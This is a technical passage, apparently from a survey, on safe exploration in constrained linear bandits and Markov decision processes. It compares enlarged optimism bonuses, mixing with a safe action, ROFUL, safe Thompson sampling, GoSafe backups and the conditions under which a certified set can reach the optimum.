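Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) combine such mixing with optimism in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*. Under a similar floor on reward, their learner plays mixtures only about $\log T$ times. They also adapt the method to Safe-LUCB's problem. The learner plays a small random action when it has too little information in some direction to guarantee that the optimum is certified, and it plays optimistically otherwise. If the slack is positive and known, regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$, as for Safe-LUCB. They don't treat the case of zero slack.

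These regret guarantees are all upper bounds for particular algorithms, so they prove that random exploration is enough under the stated assumptions, but not that every optimistic rule needs it. The two-dial example rules out only plain optimism with the standard confidence width. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) also found that Safe-LUCB without its first phase generally did poorly across 30 simulated problems. But it found that the random draws in a safe version of Thompson sampling enlarged the certified set without a separate phase.

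## When a larger optimism bonus is enough

Plain optimism adds the standard confidence width to each estimated reward. A learner that adds a larger multiple of that width does not need Safe-LUCB's random first phase, at least in linear problems where it observes costs as well as rewards. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues prove this in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) for an algorithm they call the optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit (OPLB). Their result challenges the fourth premise, that optimism may avoid the actions whose data would expand the certified set. OPLB has no separate rule for expanding that set. It plays the certified choice with the highest optimistic reward, and its average loss per round still goes to zero.

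### Mixing the optimum with a safe action

In this problem, mean reward and mean cost are both linear in the action, each with its own unknown weights, and both lie between 0 and 1. After every play, the learner gets a noisy reading of each. It also knows one safe action whose cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $\tau$. OPLB differs from plain optimism only in that it multiplies the reward bonus by a factor $\kappa$, while leaving the cost interval at its usual width.

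The learner can mix the safe action with one it cannot yet certify as safe. If the actions are dial settings, it can play a setting between the two. If the limit applies only to expected cost, it can toss a weighted coin to choose between them.

Take the simplest safe action, with zero cost and zero reward, such as leaving the machine idle. Let $r^*$ be the reward of the best feasible action and $b$ the half-width of the learner's reward and cost intervals at that action. As in Safe-LUCB's zero-slack case, the upper bound on that action's cost is at most $\tau+2b$, so the learner can certify a mixture whose weight on the action is

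$$\gamma=\frac{\tau}{\tau+2b}.$$

The estimated reward of the best action is at least $r^*-b$, and the bonus adds $\kappa b$. The mixture's optimistic reward is therefore at least $\gamma\bigl(r^*+(\kappa-1)b\bigr)$. For the unconstrained regret proof to work again, this must be at least $r^*$:

$$\tau\bigl(r^*+(\kappa-1)b\bigr)\ge r^*(\tau+2b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa\ge 1+\frac{2r^*}{\tau}.$$

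The uncertainty $b$ cancels, so one fixed factor works in every round, however little data the learner has. With a limit of 0.5 and a best reward of 1, the factor is 5. The table gives the lowest optimistic reward the mixture can have in that case.

| Half-width $b$ | Weight on the best action | With the standard bonus | With five times the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
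| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |

Plain optimism values the best action by the fraction of it that the learner can certify as safe. While the cost is uncertain, that fraction is small, and another certified action may look better. The larger bonus makes up for this discount. For instance, in the two-dial run of Safe-LUCB without its first phase, the neglected direction had an optimistic value of 0.39, compared with 0.69 for the alternative, so a bonus about 1.8 times as large would have been enough for the learner to try it.

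Once the optimistic reward of the chosen action is at least $r^*$, the loss in a round is at most $\kappa+1$ half-widths at that action, compared with two in the unconstrained proof. Setting $\kappa = 5$ therefore triples the bound on the total loss, but the bound still grows only like $\sqrt T$ because the sum of the half-widths does.

### What the safe action's slack costs

Pacchiano and colleagues use the factor $1+2/(\tau-c_0)$, which covers any safe action with a known cost, and obtain regret of order $d\sqrt T/(\tau-c_0)$ for actions with $d$ features. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, reduce the factor by taking account of the safe action's reward $r_0$:

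$$\kappa=1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}.$$

Mixing in a good safe action loses less than mixing in a worthless one. If the limit is 0.5 and the safe action costs 0.3 and earns 0.8, the earlier factor is 11 and the later one is 3. (One sentence in the later paper describes problems with a smaller ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ as harder, but its own bound implies the opposite.)

Neither bound depends on the best action's slack, so neither weakens when that action lies exactly on the limit, whereas Safe-LUCB's guarantee does. The learner never certifies such an action, but the weight it can put on the action approaches 1 as $b$ shrinks.

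Both papers also prove lower bounds. In the later one, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

$$\max\left(d\sqrt T,\ \frac{1-r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\right)$$

on all such problems. The second term comes from pairs of problems that differ in the cost of one action, which is slightly below the limit in one problem and slightly above it in the other. With a safe action of slack $s_0$ and cost differences of the same size, the learner needs on the order of $1/s_0^2$ plays of that action to tell the problems apart. If the slack is as small as order $1/\sqrt T$ and the safe action earns at most 1/2, regret has to grow in proportion to $T$.

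The upper and lower bounds don't match. The upper bound multiplies $\sqrt T$ by a factor that grows with $1/(\tau-c_0)$, whereas the second term of the lower bound doesn't depend on $T$ and becomes negligible in long runs. With a safe action that earns no reward and a slack of 0.1, the bonus factor is 21, but the second term is about 5. So the lower bound doesn't prove that a learner's regret must include the full factor in a long run. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the square in the second term is the best possible.

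The guarantees are loose for short runs. Suppose a problem has two dials, a limit of 0.5, a safe action with no cost or reward, noise of 0.5, and actions and weights of length at most 1. At 95 per cent confidence, the later paper's bound on total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 10,500, more than any learner could lose. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 145,000, or 0.14 per round.

If the learner knows an action is safe but doesn't know its cost, it can first play that action until it has a usable estimate of the slack. In Pacchiano and colleagues' procedure, this takes between 590 and 2,360 rounds for a slack of 0.5 and a run of 10,000 rounds.

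### The three actions again

In the three-action example, A earns 0.5, B earns 0.2 and measures the cost of C, and C earns 1 but may exceed the cost limit of 0.5. The learner stalled because it could not try C. Suppose now that the limit applies to the expected cost in each round, where the expectation also averages over the learner's random choice of action. Suppose also that A costs nothing and no action costs more than 1.

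The learner can then toss a fair coin between A and C in the first round. The expected cost is at most 0.5 whatever C costs, so this policy is in the certified set from the start. It earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for A alone, so an optimistic learner that knows the rewards chooses it even with the standard bonus. Each play of C gives a direct reading of its cost, and as the upper bound on that cost falls, the learner can play C more often. If the readings average their true value of 0.3, the learner certifies C outright after about 115 plays, as before. Those plays take about 150 rounds and add about 17 to the regret, compared with 92 for playing B on purpose and 5,000 for the stall.

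This method works even when the actions share no information. For ordinary bandits with $K$ arms, Pacchiano and colleagues' version, OPB, solves a small linear program in each round to divide the probability among the arms. The best division never needs more than two arms, so OPB can find it by checking single arms and pairs. With the later factor, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ times $1+(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$.

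OPB would solve the problem of the eight machines with unrelated temperatures. If machine 1 runs at 60 degrees and no motor can exceed 100, the operator can run machine 3 in a randomly chosen half of the batches and machine 1 in the rest, and the expected temperature stays at or below 80. But this limits only the average temperature, so if machine 3 runs at 100 degrees and a motor burns out at 95, the first batch on machine 3 destroys the motor.

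### When a coin toss needs a larger bonus

Plain optimism may not try C even when it is allowed to. Suppose instead that A earns 0.6 at a known cost of exactly 0.5, and that the learner can also idle, which costs and earns nothing. As far as the learner knows, C might still cost 1, so each time it plays C, it must then idle once to stay within the limit in expectation. Those two rounds together earn 1, while two rounds of A earn 1.2. A learner that knows the rewards and uses plain optimism therefore plays A in every round and loses 0.4 each time, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

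Pacchiano and colleagues give a version for nonlinear rewards and costs that solves this example. It raises each policy's optimistic reward by $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ times the gap between the policy's highest and lowest plausible expected costs. In the example the multiplier is $1/0.5=2$. C's plausible costs run from 0 to 1, so C gets a bonus of 2, which brings its optimistic reward to 3. Playing C half the time and idling otherwise then has an optimistic reward of 1.5, which beats A's 0.6. The learner certifies C after playing it about 115 times, with a regret of about 33.

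In this version the bonus depends on uncertainty about cost, and it remains even when the learner knows the rewards exactly. It serves the same purpose as the added rewards for visiting uncertain states in the algorithms of As and colleagues and of Wendl and colleagues. The fourth premise is therefore correct about plain optimism, but a learner does not necessarily need a separate procedure for enlarging the set, because a suitable bonus makes the informative choices look attractive enough when safe mixtures are available.

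### Safe Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can use a similar enlargement. Safe-LTS, the algorithm in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, estimates the reward weights, adds a random perturbation and plays the certified action that would be best if the perturbed weights were true. Its cost confidence set doesn't use the perturbation, so the random draws affect only the choice among certified actions. The perturbation must be spread widely enough for the algorithm to explore sufficiently. In *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) group Safe-LTS with the methods that scale up the reward confidence set by a fixed constant.

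When the safe action is zero, Safe-LTS has a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T/\tau$. This is larger than the optimistic methods' bounds by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is also the gap between the usual bounds for Thompson sampling and UCB without constraints.

Pacchiano and colleagues compared Safe-LTS with LC-LUCB, their own algorithm for limits that apply to every action, not just in expectation. On problems with 3, 5 and 10 features, LC-LUCB had lower regret at limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and it stayed within the limit. It also had lower regret on randomly generated problems with 5 and 10 features. Each curve averages only ten runs. The comparison supports LC-LUCB over Safe-LTS, but it doesn't test the enlarged bonus on its own, which would require also running LC-LUCB with a bonus of standard width.

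### Choosing a direction first

Hutchinson and colleagues avoid the enlarged bonus. Their algorithm, ROFUL (restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits), first picks the action $\tilde x$ with the highest standard optimistic reward from the optimistic set, which includes every action that might still be safe. Because $\tilde x$ may break the limit, ROFUL shrinks it towards zero until it can certify that the result is safe, then plays the shrunken action.

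The optimistic set contains the best feasible action whenever the confidence intervals are valid, so the first step does not discount an action for being uncertified. To see what the shrinking costs, let $w$ be the half-width at $\tilde x$ and let $r(\tilde x)$ be its true reward. The lowest plausible cost of $\tilde x$ is at most $\tau$, so its highest plausible cost is at most $\tau+2w$. ROFUL can therefore keep at least a fraction $\gamma=\tau/(\tau+2w)$ of it. If it keeps exactly that fraction, the loss is

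$$r^*-\gamma\,r(\tilde x)=\gamma\bigl(r^*-r(\tilde x)\bigr)+(1-\gamma)\,r^*\;\le\;2\gamma w\left(1+\frac{r^*}{\tau}\right).$$

The inequality holds because $r^*$ exceeds $r(\tilde x)$ by at most $2w$ and $1-\gamma=2\gamma w/\tau$. The half-width at the action ROFUL plays is $\gamma w$. With a limit of 0.5 and a best reward of 1, the loss is at most six times this half-width, which is the same bound as when the bonus is enlarged by a factor of 5, so both methods have regret of order $d\sqrt T$.

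ROFUL and a learner with an enlarged bonus can behave differently in practice when the constraint is loose. ROFUL soon has to shrink its actions little or not at all, so it acts like an ordinary optimistic learner, while the learner with the enlarged bonus keeps exploring more than it needs to. Hutchinson and colleagues report that ROFUL does better than the enlarged-bonus approach on problems with less restrictive constraints.

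ROFUL has a stronger guarantee when the best direction is clearly better than the rest. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best reward and the highest reward in any other direction. ROFUL chooses a wrong direction at most on the order of $d^2\log^2T/(\tau^2\Delta^2)$ times. Once it has found the right direction, it only has to learn how far it can go in that direction, which is a one-dimensional problem. A variant that knows $\Delta$ has regret of order $d^2/\Delta+\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, so $d$ no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$. The gap is zero whenever the learner can move smoothly from the best direction to its neighbours, so this result is mainly useful when there are finitely many directions.

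| Method | The limit applies to | Available actions | Order of regret, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPLB | Expected cost of each round's policy | Any set with a known safe action | $\bigl(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\bigr)d\sqrt T$ |
| OPB | Expected cost of each round's policy | $K$ separate arms | $\bigl(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\bigr)\sqrt{KT}$ |
| LC-LUCB | Mean cost of every action | Every action joined to the safe one by a line of actions | $\bigl(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\bigr)d\sqrt T$ |
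| Safe-LTS | Mean cost of every action | A convex set containing zero | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T/\tau$ |
| ROFUL | Mean cost of every action | Every action joined to zero by a line of actions | $d\sqrt T/\tau$ |

### Why policies can be mixed too

The mixture argument also applies to constrained Markov decision processes with small numbers of states and actions, if the limit is on the expected total cost per episode. OptCMDP's linear program represents a policy by how often it reaches each state and takes each action there (its state-action frequencies). Expected reward and expected cost are linear in these frequencies, because each is a sum of the frequencies multiplied by fixed rewards or costs. Averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third. The learner can produce the same average by tossing a coin at the start of the episode to choose which of the two policies to follow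 throughout.

Suppose a shift may have at most one hot batch on average, and the operator has a safe policy that averages 0.2. A shift has ten batches, so an untested policy causes at most ten hot ones. The operator can follow the untested policy with probability $0.8/9.8$, or in about one shift in twelve, and the safe policy otherwise, because $0.2+9.8\times0.8/9.8=1$. The operator can therefore try any policy some of the time, even without knowing anything about its dynamics. However, a shift under the untested policy may have ten hot batches.

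In 2021, Liu and colleagues (not the group that simulated hospital wards) published an algorithm for this setting that Pacchiano and colleagues describe as a direct extension of OPLB. It has zero violation, meaning that with high probability every policy it uses keeps expected cost within the limit. OptCMDP cannot guarantee this, but it doesn't need to know a safe policy.

DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration) is a 2022 algorithm by Bura and colleagues for the same setting. It adds a bonus to the reward, chooses the transition model optimistically, and estimates cost pessimistically.

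The coin toss works only when the limit applies to the whole episode. If every action in every state must satisfy the limit, choosing between whole policies at random doesn't help, because the untested policy may break the limit whenever the coin selects it. Pacchiano and colleagues note that extending their method to per-step limits requires the same condition on the available actions as LC-LUCB.

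### Where the proof fails

LC-LUCB's guarantee requires a star-convex set of actions, meaning that for every available action, every point on the line segment between it and the safe action is also available. Convex sets always have this property, but a set of separate arms does not, because there are no actions between machine 1 and machine 3. If each machine must satisfy the limit with certainty, no bonus on machine 3 is large enough to help.

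A larger bonus can still help with isolated actions if another action provides information about them, as B does about C in the original three-action example. Suppose the rewards are uncertain, with noise of 0.5, and the limit applies to every action. With the standard bonus, the learner drops B after about 51 plays, before reaching the 115 needed to certify C. With five times the bonus, it reaches 115 after about 350 rounds. The smallest factor that works is B's reward gap divided by C's slack, when the noise is the same for both. This is 1.5 here, where the slack is 0.2, but would be 15 if the slack were 0.02. The learner doesn't know C's slack in advance, so it cannot choose a factor that is certain to work. The mixture proof avoids this problem because its factor depends only on the safe action, which the learner knows.

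If a dial's range has a gap, the proof no longer applies, but the learner may still be able to reach the optimum. Suppose a dial can take any setting from 0 to 0.3, or exactly 1. Cost is proportional to the setting, the true cost at 1 is 0.4, and the limit is 0.5. The learner can infer the cost at 1 from readings at 0.3, but this multiplies any error in those readings by $1/0.3$. With the same noise and confidence level as before, it needs about 5,100 plays at 0.3 to certify setting 1. An optimistic learner may stop playing 0.3 long before that if another certified action earns more.

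Nonlinear costs cause another problem because halving a setting may not halve its cost. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that their nonlinear method cannot guarantee safety for every action, because some safe actions may be impossible to explore safely, so the method covers only limits in expectation.

The proof also needs the reward interval to be about as wide as the cost interval. In Safe-LUCB's original problem, where the learner observes only rewards, playing an action may shrink its bonus without reducing uncertainty about its cost. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that OPLB doesn't immediately achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in this setting, except in special cases.

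Finally, the safe action's cost must be strictly below the limit. If it equals the limit, the weight $\gamma$ is zero whenever the other action's highest plausible cost is above the limit, so the required bonus factor is infinite.

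## Conditions for the certified set to reach the optimum

A larger bonus cannot help a learner whose only safe action lies exactly on the limit. Other features of a problem can also stop the certified set before it reaches the optimum, whatever rule the learner follows. Proofs that the set grows far enough usually rest on some version of these six conditions:

1. The learner knows a safe seed.
2. The seed, and the actions on the way to the optimum, have slack.
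3. Data on one action limit the plausible costs of other actions.
4. A chain of certifiable steps leads from the seed to the optimum.
5. In sequential problems, the learner can get back to safety after trying something.
6. The confidence bounds are valid, but not much wider than they need to be.

A safe learner needs only some of these conditions. To find out which, we can drop a condition and look for two models that fit the same data from certified actions, one in which a further action is safe and one in which it is unsafe. This is the problem that ruled out speed 6 on the eight-speed machine.

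### A safe seed

Every safe learner needs at least one action or policy that it can certify as safe from prior knowledge alone, because its first move might otherwise violate the constraint. This starting choice doesn't have to perform well. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that for robots, a simulation or an engineer's knowledge can often supply settings that are safe but perform poorly.

One seed may not be enough if outside conditions change. An operator who knows a safe speed for cutting aluminium may not know one for titanium. Berkenkamp and colleagues call these conditions contexts and assume that the learner has at least one certified setting in every context it meets. If it has none, their program can stop for expert input. Data from one context can also supply a seed for another. In their simulation with two contexts, the learner took readings only in the first, but its model included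 a correlation between the two, so it could also certify settings in the second.

### Slack and the Lipschitz constant

If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, as SafeOpt assumes, a learner that knows the cost of an action $a'$ to within $\varepsilon$ can certify every action within a distance of

$$\frac{\xi-c(a')-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

With a limit of 1, an exactly known cost of 0.4 and $L=2$, certification extends $(1-0.4)/2=0.3$ further. With $L=6$, it extends only 0.1 further. If the cost is 0.9 instead, both distances shrink to a sixth of their length.

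| Cost of the action | $L$ | Reach if the learner knows the cost exactly | Reach if it knows the cost to within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Suppose a dial moves in steps of 0.04, and the learner can reach the best setting only by crossing a stretch of settings that all have cost 0.9. With $L=2$ and an accuracy of 0.05, the learner gets stuck on this stretch because its reach is only 0.025. It can continue once it has measured the cost to within 0.02. With $L=6$, it stays stuck even with perfect measurements. If the cost changes by at most 2 per unit, both constants are valid, but a learner given only the larger one never finds the best setting.

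On a continuous dial, the learner needs only a little more slack than its measurement error $\varepsilon$ to reach the optimum. If every point on a path from the seed to the optimum has a slack of at least $\varepsilon+\eta$, with $\eta>0$, then each step covers at least $\eta/L$ of the path, and a path of length $\ell$ takes at most about $\ell L/\eta$ steps. With a slack of 0.1, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a path of length 1, this bound is 40 steps for $L=2$ and 120 for $L=6$.

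If the seed has no slack, the reach is zero. The cost might then rise in every direction from the seed, and no data from the seed can rule this out. Under a Lipschitz assumption alone, the certified set therefore cannot grow unless the seed has slack. Other knowledge can replace slack. For example, an operator who knows that slower cutting always runs cooler can start from a speed exactly at the limit and certify every slower speed, but no faster one.

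### When safety changes abruptly

Every safe learner needs some link between the costs of different actions, as the example of the eight unrelated machines showed. A Lipschitz bound is one possible link, but it works badly when safety changes abruptly. For example, a robot moves over a floor divided into squares 1 metre wide. Solid squares have a cost of 0, holes have a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.5. The cost can change by 1 from one square to the next, so a valid $L$ must be at least 1 per metre. Certification from a solid square therefore reaches at most half a metre, which is less than the distance to the next square, so the robot can never leave its seed.

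A camera would solve this problem, because the robot could see which squares are solid before it steps on them. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, formalize this idea. In their problem, the robot's sensors give it a list of numbers, the features $\phi_s$, for every state $s$ within range. The safety of a state is

$$g(s)=\mu(\phi_s^\top\theta),$$

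where the weights $\theta$ are unknown and $\mu$ is a known increasing function. The robot must stay in states where $g(s)$ is above a threshold. It estimates $\theta$ from noisy safety readings in the states it visits, then applies the estimate to the states it can only see.

The width of the confidence interval for a visible state depends on how well earlier readings cover its features, not on distance across the floor. Once the robot has measured enough solid squares, it can certify another solid square several metres away, even one right beside a hole. It cannot certify states outside sensor range, because it has to allow for any possible features there.

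Wachi and colleagues tested their algorithm, SPO-LF, on a 25-by-25 grid where the robot saw the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. SPO-LF took no unsafe actions, compared with an average of 3.4 for a version that ignored safety and 49 for random moves. It learned faster with a wider field of view. In a second test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and safety dropped steeply at each hazard. SPO-LF again took no unsafe actions over 200 runs, while each of three widely used constrained-learning algorithms took some.

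The robot also had to start with 10 safety readings on the grid and 40 reward and safety readings in the second task. The method assumes that the features capture everything relevant to safety. If a camera cannot distinguish ice from wet road, the robot may certify an icy road as safe from readings taken on wet ones.

These experiments also provide evidence on the fourth premise of the argument against optimism, that an optimistic learner may avoid the data it needs. Reward and safety depend on the same features here, so exploring for reward also helps the robot learn about safety. But Wachi and colleagues found that optimism restricted to the certified set often left the robot stuck in a state with low reward. Its optimistic plan led to a state it couldn't yet certify, and the best certified alternative was often to stay where it was. They added a rule that sends the robot to certified states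 it is still uncertain about when it gets stuck.

### Costs that only rise

In some tasks, the designer knows which change to an action makes it less safe. For example, a drug's toxicity usually rises with its dose. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) studies actions $(s,x)$, where $s$ is a safety variable between 0 and 1, such as the dose of one drug, and $x$ covers the rest of the action, such as the dose of a second drug. The cost rises with $s$ for every $x$, while the reward can have any shape allowed by its Gaussian-process model.

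Losalka and Scarlett also assume that $s=0$ is safe for every $x$. For each $x$, the safe values of $s$ then form a single interval starting at 0, and the learner has a seed at the lower end of each interval, so it never has to cross an unsafe region to get from one $x$ to another. They can therefore compare their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, with the best feasible action overall, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best reachable one.

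Their regret bound also requires the cost to rise at some minimum rate $L'$ per unit of $s$. To see why, let $s_t$ be the highest certified value for some $x$, and let $w$ be the width of the confidence interval for the cost there. The upper end of the interval is at the limit, so the true cost is at least $\xi-w$. The cost must therefore pass the limit within a further distance of $w/L'$. If the reward rises by at most $L_f$ per unit of $s$, the learner loses at most

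$$\frac{L_f}{L'}\,w$$

by stopping at $s_t$ instead of going on to the true limit, apart from its uncertainty about the reward.

With $w=0.06$, $L_f=1$ and $L'=0.5$, this loss is at most 0.12. With $L'=0.05$, the formula gives 1.2, so the safe range might extend to the end of the dial. A nearly flat cost makes it hard to find where the safe range ends. Losalka and Scarlett argue that a condition of this kind is, in general, necessary for a meaningful regret bound.

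Their bound is proportional to $1+L_f/L'$ and, for the squared-exponential kernel, grows like $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. In a simulated trial of two drugs, efficacy peaked at intermediate doses while toxicity kept rising. M-SafeOpt gave no unsafe doses, and its average regret fell towards zero. Two comparison methods, including Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt, kept testing poor doses. M-SafeOpt left parts of the safe region uncertified because a higher dose there could not have beaten the best dose it had found. A learner can therefore reach the optimum without certifying the whole feasible set.

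The proof relies on monotonicity, but not every safe learner needs it. The linear problems in the earlier sections, for example, had no known safe direction.

### Why a Lipschitz bound cannot cross an unsafe gap

Suppose a dial is safe at settings below 0.4 and above 0.6 but not in between, and the seed lies below 0.4. A learner that certifies settings only through a valid Lipschitz constant can never certify one above 0.6.

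The proof is by contradiction. Let $g$ be any unsafe setting in the gap, so that $c(g)>\xi$. Consider the first time the learner certifies a setting $a$ beyond $g$. It must do so from a certified setting $a'$ on the near side, so $a'<g<a$. Let $u(a')$ be the upper confidence bound on the cost of $a'$. The certification requires

$$u(a')+L\,(a-a')\le\xi.$$

But $g$ is closer to $a'$ than $a$ is, and both $L$ and the confidence bound are valid, so

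$$c(g)\;\le\;c(a')+L\,(g-a')\;\le\;u(a')+L\,(a-a')\;\le\;\xi.$$

This contradicts $c(g)>\xi$. The learner therefore never certifies anything beyond $g$.

The proof doesn't depend on the width of the gap, so even a single unsafe setting stops the learner. Better data don't help either, because the argument holds even if $u(a')$ equals the true cost. In the earlier example with a limit of 1 and $L=2$, a setting that costs 0.4 must be more than 0.3 away from any unsafe setting, and the learner can certify settings only up to 0.3 away. A learner with too small a constant, say 0.5, would certify settings up to 1.2 away and might cross the gap, but it might also choose an unsafe setting inside it.

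With two or more dials, the learner may be able to go around an unsafe region. The same proof applies to any straight line between two settings, so an unsafe region that completely surrounds the optimum still keeps the learner from reaching it.

The proof applies only to Lipschitz-type assumptions. SGP-UCB, for example, which starts with random exploration, can certify actions beyond a gap if its seed set is rich enough. A connected safe region is therefore necessary for SafeOpt but not for every safe learner. To reach the optimum, every safe learner does need data from certified actions to eventually rule out all models in which the optimum is unsafe.

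### Testing outside the set with a backup

A learner can also cross a gap if it can interrupt a test that is going badly. SafeOpt picks a policy, runs it to the end and then checks whether the run was safe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses a robot's ability to monitor its state during a run and switch policies before the run becomes unsafe.

Their algorithm searches for the best parameters of a controller, such as how strongly a motor reacts to a tilt. It records as safe not just parameters but pairs of parameters and starting states, and it works in three stages:

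1. Starting from the robot's usual state, run SafeOpt on the parameters until it can neither enlarge the certified set nor improve on the best policy found.
2. Explore other starting states along with parameters for them, using only certified pairs. This shows from which states the robot can recover and which parameters would let it do so.
3. Start from a certified state and try parameters that are not certified. If the state reaches the border of the certified region, switch to a backup policy that is safe from there.

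If a stage 3 run finishes without interruption, GoSafe adds its parameters and starting state to the certified set. It then returns to the first two stages and explores around the new parameters, which may lie on the far side of an unsafe gap. An interrupted run doesn't prove that the parameters are unsafe, so GoSafe may try them again later, once it can recover from more states.

GoSafe still uses only certified policies. It has certified the combined policy of running the new parameters and switching to the backup at the border, but not the new parameters by themselves.

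On the eight-speed machine, an operator who can watch the temperature during a batch can try speed 6, which was out of reach before. If the motor heats up by another half a degree after the operator slows it down, the operator can wait until 79.5 degrees before doing so. Speed 6 settles at 79 degrees, so the batch finishes and the operator learns that the speed is safe. But if the motor heats up by another 2 degrees, the operator has to slow it down at 78 degrees and never finds out where speed 6 would have settled.

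Baumann and colleagues guarantee that GoSafe finds the best policy only under a corresponding assumption, that the state stays away from the border of the largest region the robot can safely learn to recover from while that policy runs. Otherwise GoSafe interrupts the best policy every time. The method also assumes that the system changes smoothly and without randomness, that the robot can monitor its state continuously, and that the learner can start tests from different states. GoSafe does not help when the harm is immediate or nobody can reverse the action, as with a single large dose of a drug.

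Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm that must keep the pole upright. After 20 runs of the first stage and 100 of the second, GoSafe began trying uncertified parameters. It interrupted most of these runs but eventually found a second safe region, with a slightly better controller than the best in the first region. The pole never fell. In two trials, a method that allows failures found a similar controller after 28 and 18 runs, with 10 and 7 failures.

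The other method used a model that let it explore faster, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. GoSafe's test also departed from the theory, because the robot received measurements only 50 times a second and the confidence intervals used a fixed factor of 3 instead of the one in the proof. The test therefore shows that the method can work on a real machine, but it doesn't confirm the safety guarantee.

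### A way back to safety

In a sequential problem, the learner must also avoid states that satisfy the constraints but that it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiing down into a valley that has no lift. The skier is unhurt but cannot explore anywhere else, so the certified set is no longer useful outside the valley.

Standard exploration methods exclude such cases by assuming ergodicity, meaning that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption, because they can break. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again to gather more data.

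Their alternative is to allow only policies from which the learner can return. Suppose the learner follows an exploration policy from its home state $s_0$, and somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy such that

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\Pr(\text{the return policy reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T)\bigr]\ge\delta,$$

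where the average is over the recall time, chance events and the models the learner considers possible. This is weaker than pessimism. With $\delta=0.8$, the learner accepts up to a 20 per cent chance of not getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of safe states, though simpler, isn't enough. In their example, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one keeps the chance of returning at 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. The safety of the shared state therefore depends on what the learner does next and how often it comes back.

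A safe learner also needs a single return policy that is good enough across the plausible models. It is not enough for each model to contain some way back. In another example, two models are equally likely, and the way back is through a different exit in each. The learner knows for certain that a way back exists but can only guess which exit to take.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. Every policy that passes is $\delta$-safe, but some $\delta$-safe policies fail. A learner can therefore miss the optimum even when it has enough data to certify it, because doing so would take too much computation.

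Wachi and colleagues certify a state only if the state itself is safe, the robot can reach it through certified states, and the robot can return from it to previously certified states.

Every safe learner needs a way to continue safely from any state it may enter, but it doesn't strictly need a way back to the start. Requiring a way back keeps the rest of the environment available for exploration. But if a one-way ramp leads to a safe room that contains the best place to work, a robot that must always be able to return will never go there. When a task restarts after every episode, the restart returns the learner to the start, as long as nothing breaks during the episode.

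### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

Every certification so far has relied on valid confidence bounds. For the Gaussian-process interval $\mu\pm\beta\sigma$, the proven formula for $\beta$ is the assumed bound $B$ on the function's norm plus a noise term. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that all SafeOpt implementations they know of replace this formula with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed $\beta$ of 2, 3 or 4.

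To see whether this matters, SafeOpt was run 10,000 times on a simulated function with a norm of 10. The two tests based on the formula allowed a failure probability of 1 per cent, or about 100 failures in 10,000 runs.

| How they set $\beta$ | Runs with at least one unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

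All these runs used the same function, so the failure rates don't apply to other tasks. In a test on 100 random functions with $\beta$ fixed at 2, the intervals failed to contain the true function in 27 per cent of data sets on average, but the rate varied greatly between functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same factor of 2 on a real drone and tested no unsafe settings in 30 experiments, but the proof of safety doesn't apply when the factor is chosen by rule of thumb.

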